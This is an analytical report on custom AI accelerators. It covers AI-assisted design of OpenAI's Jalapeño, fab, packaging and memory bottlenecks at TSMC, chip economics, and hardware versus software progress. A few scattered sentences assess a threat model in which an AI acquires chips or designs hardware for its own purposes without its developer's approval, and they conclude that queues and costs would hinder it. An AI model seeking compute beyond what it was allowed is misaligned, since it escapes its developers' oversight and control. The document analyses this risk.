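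There is better evidence that AI improved the circuits themselves. OpenAI says it started using o3-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on Jalapeño in early 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Altogether, the models' changes shrank the cells of the vector unit by about 13% and those of the matrix unit by about 10%, and the new circuits worked in the manufactured chips. Shan and colleagues had reported 8% for the vector unit in August, so the exact figure is uncertain.

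Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* stresses that these savings apply only to parts of the chip. OpenAI hasn't said how much of Jalapeño those parts occupy. If arithmetic circuits took up 39% of the area, as they did in Google's second TPU, a 10% saving in that area would free about 4% of the chip.

OpenAI's models have also improved circuits that AMD, a more experienced company, had already refined. AMD measured gains of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, speed and area on blocks of its flagship GPU, though the typical block gained less. It has put some of the changes into a design that it sent for manufacture. OpenAI describes this as about a year of normal progress in under five months.

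#### Tests on whole processors

OpenAI also tested whether its models could design a complete, though very small, processor. It gave them two open-source cores of the kind used in simple embedded devices and asked them to raise the number of instructions completed per second. A design scored zero if it gave a wrong answer or grew to more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise the score depended on instructions per clock cycle multiplied by the estimated clock speed. This stops a model from scoring well with a design that does more in each cycle but has much longer cycles.

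GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model tested, had the highest average on both cores. All five models did better when they wrote a core from a written specification than when they tried to improve the existing one. OpenAI cautions that a model starting afresh can do better by leaving out features the test doesn't reward, such as performance counters. The area limit was also very generous, and the clock speeds were estimated before physical layout. Designing an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors is a much bigger job than designing either core.

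Academic work also shows quick gains on narrow problems. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes ArchAgent, a system Berkeley researchers built on a Google DeepMind program. They used it to invent rules for which data a processor should discard when its cache fills up. In two days it found a rule that made processors 5.3% faster than the best earlier rule on a set of Google's workloads. On an older benchmark that researchers had worked on for years, it needed 18 days to gain 0.9%. Sagar Karandikar, who worked on ArchAgent, said there was "still a lot of human guidance".

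Igor Markov, a longtime researcher of chip-design software, told Tom's Hardware that some of the biggest gains from AI come from mundane tasks. Engineers often describe a chip's power wiring in ordinary English, and someone then has to convert the description into a form that design tools accept. AI has cut this job from a couple of days to a couple of hours. Markov is more optimistic about agents that manage the whole process, for example by detecting early that a run will fail and restarting it.

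#### The AlphaChip dispute

The longest argument about AI in chip design concerns AlphaChip, Google's system for arranging large blocks on a chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes how the system treats layout as a game, starting with an empty grid and placing one component at a time. It gets a score for the quality of the finished layout and adjusts its strategy to improve the next one. Google first trains it on blocks from older TPUs, so that it starts a new chip with some experience.

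Google says that AlphaChip takes hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those human experts make in weeks or months, and that it has used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of TPU. Ho helped create AlphaChip before moving to OpenAI.

Other researchers doubted the comparison. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported that commercial software often did better, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Google's engineers replied in 2024 that the group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power, stopped the training too early and tested the system on outdated kinds of chip. Markov, another critic, argued that Google had not released enough data for anyone to check its original results.

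The San Diego test left out pre-training, which is a serious flaw because the method's main idea is learning from earlier chips. But Google has mostly compared AlphaChip with its own engineers, and Markov says placement software now routinely beats people. Comparing AlphaChip with the best competing software on a modern chip would be a harder test, and outsiders can't do that on Google's confidential designs. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts work, but weaker evidence that other software would have done worse.

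AlphaChip speeds up only placement, which is one part of one stage of chip design. If it cuts placement from six weeks to a day on a project where verification takes nine months, the tape-out date may hardly move.

### What software cannot hurry

After tape-out, the foundry builds the chip one layer at a time, finishing each layer before starting the next. For each one, machines coat the wafer, shine light through a mask, etch away material, clean the surface and inspect it. Foundries commonly need a day or more per mask layer. The 5-nanometre design by Liu and colleagues had 70 mask layers, which implies at least ten weeks even if the wafers never wait for a machine. A customer can pay for priority, but that mainly shortens the time wafers spend waiting.

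Jalapeño gives some idea of how much this limits the gains from faster design. OpenAI started hiring about 41 months before most of the chips are due, and about 25 of those months come after tape-out. Even if the team had finished the entire design in a day, the chips would still have taken about 25 months to arrive, so the project would have been only about 1.6 times faster. The same limit applies to an AI that designs a chip for its own purposes, however clever it is.

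Nvidia has taken less than 25 months. It taped out its Rubin GPU in October 2025, one month before Jalapeño, and racks were starting to reach customers by August 2026. A company with an established production line can evidently complete the stages after tape-out in under a year. OpenAI's longer wait includes a slow increase in production over 2027, and some of it may be due to queues for factory capacity.

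AI can help indirectly by improving verification, which makes a second tape-out less likely. Avoiding one can save months of factory time. Jalapeño's first version worked well enough to run large models, but OpenAI still went ahead with a revised version, which Shan and colleagues expect to do about 25% more work per watt.

AI can also shorten the software work that follows the first chips. OpenAI's engineers used AI to get the three open-weight models in its published tests running well on Jalapeño within two months, though the models weren't in its original production plan. On selected parts of one of those models, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code OpenAI's experts had written. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. Programming a new chip has often taken longer than designers hoped, so shortening that work could matter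 as much as the faster tape-out.

### The one-time cost

A company has to pay for the design, the software and the masks before it has any chips to use. Reuters reported in February 2025, citing people in the industry, that one version of a chip for a large programme could cost $500 million, and that software and supporting equipment could double the cost. OpenAI has not published its own costs.

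Masks are a smaller part of the total. Liu and colleagues estimate a cost of more than $6 billion for over 200 sets at 5 nanometres, or roughly $30 million per set, and Reuters also put a tape-out at tens of millions of dollars. A set for Jalapeño's 3-nanometre process probably costs more. The revised version needs new masks too, and OpenAI has to pay for them however many chips it makes.

The design is worth paying for if it saves enough on each chip. Call the one-time cost *F* and the saving per chip *s*. The number of chips needed to recover the cost is:

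**break-even volume = *F* / *s***

Each custom chip saves the price of the GPUs that would have done the same work, minus the cost of making the chip. Suppose a GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, sells for $40,000 and a Jalapeño costs $20,000 to make. Both figures are invented because the real ones are confidential. In OpenAI's tests on the DeepSeek R1 model, one Jalapeño did about 83% as much work as one GB300 at peak throughput. It therefore replaces $33,200 worth of GPU and saves $13,200. With a one-time cost of $500 million, OpenAI would break even after about 37,900 chips.

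| Assumption changed | Saving per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13,200 | 37,900 |
| One-time cost doubles to $1 billion | $13,200 | 75,800 |
| Nvidia cuts its price to $30,000 | $4,900 | 102,000 |
| Nvidia cuts its price to $24,000 | Less than zero | Never |

The number of chips needed to break even depends more on Nvidia's price than on the design cost. Doubling the design cost doubles that number, but if Nvidia cut its price by 40%, no number of chips would be enough.

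Electricity changes the result only slightly. At rated power, one Jalapeño uses about 470 watts less than the GPU capacity it replaces, which saves about $2,000 over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The benefit is much larger for a company that can't get more electricity, because the chip lets it do work it would otherwise have to turn away.

OpenAI plans to make far more chips than it needs to break even. A complete Jalapeño system draws about 1,250 watts per chip, so the 37,900 chips needed to break even would draw 47 megawatts. Shan and colleagues give OpenAI's next goal as 100 megawatts, or 80,000 chips. Tan told analysts that Broadcom is contractually committed to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, or about a million chips if all were Jalapeños.

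A buyer who wanted only 5,000 chips would pay $100,000 per chip for the design alone, more than twice the assumed price of a GPU. An AI trying to get a modest amount of hardware for itself would have the same problem and would do much better to rent or buy GPUs.

### The cost of being late

Rivals keep improving while a company designs its chip. Suppose the new chip is *g* times as good as the best rival today, that it arrives *T* years from now, and that rivals get better by a factor of *r* each year. By the time it arrives, the best rival is *r* × *r* × … as good as today's, with one *r* for each year. So the chip's advantage on arrival is:

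**advantage on arrival = *g* / *r*ᵀ**

If a chip is twice as good as those on the market but arrives two years late, and the market improves by 1.5 times a year, the chip will be only 2 / 2.25, or 0.89, times as good as what the company could have bought by then. A late chip is still better than the alternatives only if the delay is shorter than log *g* / log *r* years, where *g* is its original advantage and *r* is the market's yearly improvement. In this example the limit is 1.7 years.

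Jalapeño did 1.7 times as much work per watt as the GB300 on DeepSeek R1. The table applies the formula to that gain, counting from August 2026, when OpenAI published the result. The first two rates come from Nvidia's GPUs, whose memory bandwidth grew 17-fold and arithmetic speed 80-fold between 2012 and 2022. The third rate treats Rubin's roughly twofold lead over the GB300 at ordinary speeds as one year's progress.

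| Rivals' improvement per year | Advantage at first deployment, December 2026 | Advantage when most chips arrive, December 2027 | Delay that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 times | 1.55 | 1.16 | 22 months |
| 1.55 times | 1.47 | 0.95 | 15 months |
| 2 times | 1.35 | 0.67 | 9 months |

By the end of 2027, the slowest of the three rates of GPU improvement would erase most of the measured gain, and the other two would erase all of it. The slowest rate may be the most realistic for efficiency, because the ten-year figures measure speed per chip and GPUs also came to use more power over that period. Rival chips also improve in jumps rather than smoothly. Rubin was already shipping in August 2026, so an operator buying then could have had the next jump immediately.

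The formula underestimates Jalapeño's advantage in one way, because it holds *g* fixed while the chip improves. The value of 1.7 comes from the first version. If the revised version does 25% more work per watt, *g* becomes about 2.1, and the advantage in December 2027 rises from 0.67 to 0.84 at the fastest rate and from 0.95 to 1.18 at the middle one. Better software could add more, though Nvidia's software will improve too.

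Even with an advantage below one, the chips would still be useful, because OpenAI could get them at a lower profit margin than Nvidia charges, and Ho told Axios that the company needs chips from every supplier it can find. If rivals improve by a factor of 1.55 each year, a chip loses about 3.6% of its advantage with each month of delay. The AI-designed circuits that freed perhaps 4% of Jalapeño's area were therefore worth about as much as finishing one month sooner, even if all the freed area went to useful work. If OpenAI's agents brought the tape-out forward by several months, that was worth more.

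The advantage also fades after the chip arrives, so a developer has to keep designing new ones and pay the one-time cost again for each. OpenAI said in August that a second generation was deep in development and a third was taking shape. Futurum Group suggests watching how long the second one takes, since a team already in place with working software should finish faster than it did the first time.

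## Access to factories, packaging and memory

A design that has reached tape-out is a set of files. To turn it into accelerators, a company needs a foundry to make the processors, a memory maker to supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a plant to package the two together, and machines to test the result. In late 2026 there was a queue for each. Every accelerator needs all four, so the scarcest one limits how many can be delivered. A buyer with 100,000 processors, memory for 80,000 and packaging for 60,000 gets 60,000 accelerators and has to store the other 40,000 processors.

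### Few suppliers

TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the main companies that make leading-edge chips for outside customers, and TSMC is far ahead. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) puts TSMC's share of the whole foundry market, including older processes, at 70.4% in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC also dominates at 3 nanometres. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC*, lists recent accelerators from Google, Microsoft and Amazon as TSMC 3-nanometre chips, along with OpenAI's Jalapeño. Nvidia's Rubin uses the same process, so companies that design their own chips to depend less on Nvidia still compete with it for factories.

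HBM has a similar problem. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it.

### The queues in late 2026

**Processor wafers.** TrendForce cites a report that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity rose from about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter. Demand rose faster. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst suggested that customers wanted 30% to 50% more than TSMC could supply at 3 nanometres and below. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, called the gap "very big" but wouldn't give a number.

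In October, TSMC forecast that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after checking its customers' finances and electricity supplies (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Asian chip shares were falling that day on doubts about AI spending, so TSMC had a reason to sound confident. But it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion this year based on that forecast, up from $41 billion in 2025.

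TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered mass production in late 2025. Wei expects its capacity to more than double in 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre production and building four new 3-nanometre fabs (chip factories). The dates below come from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and from 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), which reports on the October call.

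| New 3-nanometre fab | Planned start of mass production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

Wei said in January that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC's spending in 2026 adds almost nothing to that year's supply and only a little to 2027's. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* traces the present shortage to TSMC's decision to hold its capital spending roughly flat after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The caution made sense, since most of a foundry's costs are buildings and machines it must pay for even if customers disappear. TSMC now has about 20 fabs under construction, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

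**Packaging.** In TSMC's CoWoS process, the processor and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin base that carries the wiring between them. TSMC makes interposers on separate wafers, so the industry also measures packaging capacity in wafers. Wei said in July that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

Published estimates of the capacity differ a good deal. The higher 2027 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, which cites industry estimates, and Chen's (2026) *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, which cites market talk. TrendForce (2026) and TrendForce each report a set of investors' estimates. The second set is annual and counted in "units", so the table divides it by 12 and assumes the units are wafers. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports forecasts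 of customers' demand, rather than capacity, by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm.

| Estimate of TSMC's CoWoS wafers per month | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry estimates, in Tom's Hardware | Over 106,000 | 227,000 (target) |
| Investors, in TrendForce's June report | 120,000–140,000 | |
| Investors, in TrendForce's other report | About 108,000 | About 167,000 |
| Market talk, in Chen | | At least 200,000 |
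| DIGITIMES forecast of demand | | 180,000 |

Part of the spread probably comes from timing. When capacity is growing this quickly, a figure for December is much higher than the average for the year.

Packaging capacity is easier to expand than wafer capacity because it doesn't need the extreme-ultraviolet printing machines used for advanced processors, which cost more than $150 million each. TrendForce reported that TSMC forecast in May that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or roughly 19-fold overall. Investors cited in TrendForce's June report expected the packaging shortfall to shrink from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026. Packaging lines were still full in November, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). If the packaging shortage eases in 2027 while wafers become scarcer, processors will become the main limit.

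**Testing and equipment.** Newer chips take longer to test. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Blackwell takes three to four times as long as the generation before it, and that Rubin could take seven times as long as that older generation. A machine that tested 700 of the older chips a day would test about 200 Blackwells or 100 Rubins. Wei said in July that test machines were in short supply.

Buying more machines also takes longer. Delivery times for chipmaking equipment used to be three to six months and are now up to eight. Chen says packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. By July TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, and it has reportedly stopped haggling over prices to get its machines on time.

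**Memory.** Supply also appears to be tight, though the evidence is less direct. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's own was 67.7%. Margins that high usually mean that buyers have no alternative. Faisal reports that Tesla has cut the planned memory in a car computer from 32 to 24 gigabytes because of rising prices. Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt* (2026) describes a shortage of the blank silicon wafers that foundries and memory makers start from. Formosa Sumco, which makes these wafers, was running at full capacity in November. It warned that the shortage could grow because earlier plans had often failed to allow for logic chips, HBM and CoWoS all expanding at once.

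Some of the memory an accelerator needs also competes with its processor for wafers. TSMC lists the base chips of HBM stacks among the products that use its 3-nanometre capacity.

Shortages of cheaper parts can hold up an accelerator too. Jacobs reports in *Broadcom sounds the alarm* that Broadcom complained of too few lasers and circuit boards. Wei said that power-management chips, which foundries make on decades-old processes, were also scarce.

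### How TSMC divides its capacity

Despite the shortage, TSMC has raised prices much less than it would take to make some buyers give up. Wei told analysts that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold increase and that TSMC wants them to succeed. For 2027, TSMC is reportedly considering increases of 5% to 10% on advanced wafers and up to 20% on packaging, though it has not confirmed the packaging increase. A customer that wants more than its original allocation might pay up to 25% extra. If these figures are right, a rich newcomer can't simply outbid everyone else.

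Allocation starts with forecasts. Customers tell TSMC what they expect to need, by late 2025 as much as three years ahead, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). TSMC then discounts the total. Wei said he believes every customer tells him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three companies each expect to win half of a market and order chips accordingly, their orders will total 150% of what the market can use, even if each forecast is sincere. TSMC therefore checks whether customers' data centres, racks and power supplies exist, and in doing so learns a good deal about who is buying and why.

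Buyers can strengthen their claim on supply by committing money. Jacobs reports that many now sign three- or four-year agreements, and that Samsung is arranging three- to five-year supply contracts with its large clients. Some buyers also pay in advance, as Nvidia has done. Prepayment shows the supplier that the order is real, and the buyer bears the loss if it cancels.

Wei said in April that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers", but the allocation of capacity still favours large, established ones. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said that Nvidia and Apple continued to dominate TSMC's advanced capacity. DIGITIMES reports that accelerator customers get CoWoS capacity first, which pushes orders for server processors to outside packaging firms. Both reports can be consistent with Wei's statement, because a company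 that has ordered in huge volumes for years has the most believable forecast and the earliest place in TSMC's plan.

Companies' shares of manufacturing and packaging capacity can change. Amazon got more 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 after it sent more finished chip designs to be manufactured, Chen reports. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) describes a Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD's share of packaging will rise in 2027 and Nvidia's will fall. Even so, DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's orders to grow by 400,000 packaging wafers in 2027, slightly more than the total demand from Broadcom and MediaTek, two companies that help other firms build custom chips.

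### Tesla's AI5

A smaller customer often reaches TSMC through a design partner with its own allocation, and then it has to queue twice. Tesla is in this position with AI5, the successor to the computer in its current cars. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had aimed for volume production around mid-2027.

A shortage of 3-nanometre wafers may delay large-scale use of Tesla's AI5 chip in cars until 2028. Faisal, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Global Unichip (GUC), the TSMC affiliate handling AI5, will give priority for its limited wafers to cloud companies, starting with Google's server processors and Microsoft's in-house chips. GUC will get substantially more wafers in 2027 but still expects to fall short of what its largest customers want. Tesla has plenty of money, with planned capital spending of about $20 billion in 2026, and the design doesn't seem to be holding AI5 back,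 since industry reports earlier in the year said it had already reached tape-out.

The report relies on unnamed supply-chain sources. Musk instead explains that AI5 will go first into Tesla's humanoid robots, and that the existing computer is good enough for its cars. That may be true, but Tesla would also have to choose which product gets the chips if it were short of them.

Waiting in a queue reduces a new accelerator's advantage just as slow design does. If rivals improve 1.55-fold a year, the middle rate used earlier, the accelerator loses about 35% of its advantage during a one-year wait.

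### How much capacity 100,000 chips would use

An order of 100,000 accelerators of Jalapeño's size would take up only a small share of TSMC's output. The estimate below depends on these assumptions:

- The processor is a single die (one piece of silicon) of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a foundry can print in one exposure. Jalapeño's true size may be smaller.
- Wafers are 300 millimetres across, and 70% of the dies on each one are usable.
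- Packaging ruins 5% of the accelerators, so the order needs about 105,300 good dies.
- Each accelerator has six HBM stacks of roughly 140 square millimetres. Jalapeño has about three-quarters of the memory bandwidth of a Rubin package, which has eight stacks.
- With gaps and edges, the interposer measures 2,000 square millimetres.

A common approximation for the number of dies of area *A* that fit on a wafer of diameter *d* is:

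**dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² / 4*A* − π*d* / √(2*A*)**

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For an 800-square-millimetre die this gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, so 64 whole dies, of which about 45 are usable. The order therefore needs 105,300 / 44.8, or about 2,350 processor wafers.

For the interposer, the formula gives 35.3 − 14.9, or about 20 per wafer, so the order needs about 5,260 packaging wafers. As a rough check, DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them on 2.165 million wafers, an average of about 10.3 per wafer. At that rate the order would need about 9,700 wafers. That average is probably too low for this order, because it includes packages much larger than Jalapeño's and some of the wafers go to other kinds of chip.

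| | Wafers needed | TSMC's output in one month | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre processor wafers | 2,350 | 160,000–175,000 | 1.3–1.5% |
| Packaging wafers, at 20 per wafer | 5,260 | 106,000–140,000 | 3.8–5.0% |
| Packaging wafers, at 10.3 per wafer | 9,700 | 106,000–140,000 | 6.9–9.2% |

If only 45% of the dies were usable, the order would need about 3,650 processor wafers, or a little over 2% of a month's output. The order also needs about 630,000 HBM stacks.

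The packaging share is several times the processor share, which helps explain why packaging has been a persistent bottleneck. A million chips, roughly Broadcom's commitment for 2027, would need ten times as much of everything. Over a year, that is a little over 1% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output at the second-quarter rate, but between 3% and 8% of its 2026 packaging output.

A buyer who wanted 5,000 chips would need only about 120 processor wafers, less than 0.1% of a month's output, which TSMC could physically fit in with little disruption. But a buyer with no history of orders, no data centre for TSMC to inspect and no partner willing to give up wafers would struggle to get a place in the queue at all. An AI seeking hardware without its developer's approval would start in that position.

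### Ways around the queue

#### Another foundry

A company can't send the same design files to Samsung or Intel, because each foundry has its own transistors and rules for drawing them. Wei estimates that adopting a new foundry takes about five years, including time to learn the technology, make test chips, prepare the factory and increase production.

He has an obvious interest in making switching sound hard. A team that kept its logic design would have to redo the physical layout, the masks and the first tests. At the fastest times in the earlier table of design stages, that takes a little over a year, not counting the time to increase production. Five years looks more like the time a company needs to move a whole product line with confidence. Stratechery agrees that switching takes years and adds that the new process may turn out worse. It argues that large buyers should accept these drawbacks,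 since TSMC will invest faster only if it fears losing business, and the revenue lost to shortages could far exceed the cost of switching.

Musk is trying to build a foundry, called Terafab, for Tesla and SpaceX. He is aiming for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but says the dates are very uncertain. TSMC has discussed using some of Terafab's capacity but insists on operating any fab it shares, while Musk wants Terafab to run its own fabs.

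#### Packaging somewhere else

Moving only the packaging to another supplier is easier. Intel's method, EMIB, connects chips through small silicon bridges set into the package base where the chips meet. This makes big packages cheaper than placing a large interposer under all the chips. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google to use a newer version for its next TPU in the first half of 2028.

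DIGITIMES also expects the packaging firms ASE and Amkor to receive orders for 466,000 wafers of CoWoS-like work in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. That is about a fifth of its forecast for TSMC.

TSMC welcomes Intel's competition in packaging, because it can still sell the processors that Intel packages. But a new packaging line may not deliver on time. In October an analyst asked whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel and then run short. Wei hinted that it would, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. TSMC's own lines are full, so it isn't clear what capacity it would use.

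#### Older processes

A company can avoid the 3-nanometre queue by using an older process, but its chip will be slower and use more power. According to *Defying Moore*, going back from 3 to 7 nanometres makes a chip only 1.45 times slower. The extra power use matters more to a company that is short of electricity.

Judging by TSMC's revenue, most of the new demand is for newer processes. Its 3-nanometre sales rose by roughly 70% between the first and third quarters of 2026, while sales from the 7-nanometre family barely changed. But TSMC is moving 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work and shifts capacity between generations, so waits for older processes may lengthen too. An older accelerator that uses HBM also needs the same memory and packaging as a new one.

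#### No high-bandwidth memory

A chip that doesn't use HBM can avoid the queues for both memory and packaging. Taalas's hardwired HC1 uses no HBM, but it needs far more processor silicon. A single copy of DeepSeek R1 would take 84 of these chips, which is nearly two wafers at about 44 usable chips per wafer.

Ordinary memory chips are another substitute, but they deliver data much more slowly than HBM, which lowers the maximum speed per user. They might suit a service that answers many people slowly, but it would give up speed, the most clearly demonstrated advantage of custom chips. Tesla's cut suggests that ordinary memory isn't cheap either.

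### Huawei without TSMC

US export rules have kept Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, from ordering chips at TSMC since 2020, so it relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest foundry. Because SMIC can't buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, it prints the finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older machines. This takes more machine time and creates more chances for defects.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls, so his estimate may be low, and Huawei's output has probably grown since. But some of Huawei's accelerators contained dies that TSMC had made for another Chinese customer, before it discovered that they matched Huawei's and stopped the shipments in 2024. Huawei therefore made fewer chips without TSMC than it sold.

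Huawei's 200,000 chips are a fifth of the million or so that Broadcom's 2027 commitment represents, and each did less work per watt than Nvidia's best. Huawei made them with its own experienced chip designers, strong government support and five years of effort. A buyer without those advantages would probably get far fewer.

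## Chip gains compared with software gains

While a developer waits for a factory, its researchers can keep improving the software that runs on its existing chips. Better training methods and data let it reach the same ability with less computation, which has much the same effect as owning more chips. A custom chip that arrives in two years therefore competes with two years of software progress as well as with newer GPUs.

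### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI does the work of researchers at AI companies. It finds better training methods, and the better AI they produce then finds still better methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML (which makes chipmaking machines), so existing factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

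| Loop | Delay | What causes the delay | Room for improvement | Chance of accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | Training a new leading model | About a trillion-fold | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months | Fitting new technology into factories and making a stock of chips | About a million-fold | 65% |
| Chip production | Years | Building new factories | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth | 80% |

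The last column is a rough estimate of the chance that each loop, running alone, would keep speeding up once AI did all the work. That happens if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. Forethought estimates that doubling the thinking that goes into AI software produces about 1.2 doublings in efficiency, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Doubling all hardware research, including its laboratories and equipment, has historically produced about five doublings in computing per dollar. The chip loop is slower, but by these figures it gains more from each doubling of research effort.

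Davidson and his co-authors expect the loops to start in the order the table lists them. Software comes first because the work is entirely virtual, AI companies can record their own engineers doing it, and quick results give them a reason to automate it. Chip design comes second because much of the knowledge passes from one engineer to another at companies that don't build AI, and testing an idea often takes a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it also needs advanced robots.

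This order applies to full automation. Partial versions of the first two loops already overlap, since OpenAI's models helped design Jalapeño while AI was helping researchers train new models. "Many months" is optimistic for a company's first chip, though Nvidia has completed the stages after tape-out in under a year. With the current kind of chip technology, the estimated room for improvement is only about 100-fold. The million-fold figure assumes that engineers can get close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit.

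### Sixfold a year

The best-known recent estimate of software progress comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models differ in training computation but share the same methods, so the comparison shows how much ability extra computation buys. They credited the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. In their formula, a model's ability *C* depends on its training computation *F*:

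**C = k × ln F + b**

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e* to the power of 1.77 is about 6. Each year, developers therefore needed about a sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same ability.

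The plausible range runs from no gain to 50-fold, mostly because estimates of *k* differ across the three model families. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the higher figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

The best custom chips deliver one to about two times as many tokens per watt or per dollar as the best GPU of the same year. The table shows how long software would take to match a twofold gain, and a fivefold gain like the one estimated for the hardwired HC1. The last column covers the roughly two years between OpenAI settling on Jalapeño's architecture and the planned start of deployment.

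| Software gain per year | Time to match a twofold chip gain | Time to match a fivefold chip gain | Software gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6 months | 14 months | 16-fold |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 11 months | 36-fold |
| 20-fold | 3 months | 6 months | 400-fold |

At the central estimate, software improves 36-fold in the time it takes a chip that is at best twice as good to reach the data centre. But the software figure measures the computation needed to train a model, while most of the measured chip gains are for running one, and a model that took less computation to train doesn't always take less to run.

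By the same formula, a chip that doubled a developer's training computation would raise ability by roughly 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 units. The leading models have been gaining 0.55 units a year, so this would equal about two and a half months of progress. Nobody has yet shown that a custom chip trains models twice as efficiently as the best GPU of its year.

### Why the gains multiply

Better chips remain useful as software improves, because the two gains multiply. If software becomes 36 times more efficient and a new chip doubles the computing a developer can afford, the developer has the equivalent of 72 times as much computing. Between two developers with equally good software, the one with the better chip stays ahead.

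Some software improvements also work better with more computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations, and a better one in 2026 with three times as many. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look about three times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The rest of the apparent gain came from more computing power. Davidson expects this effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

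Hardwired chips are an exception because they can't benefit from any later improvement that changes most of the model's weights, so they fall behind sooner when software improves faster.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, but that computing may still be the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, which reports similar remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

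As part of his evidence, Kaplan compares a model's general ability with its pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

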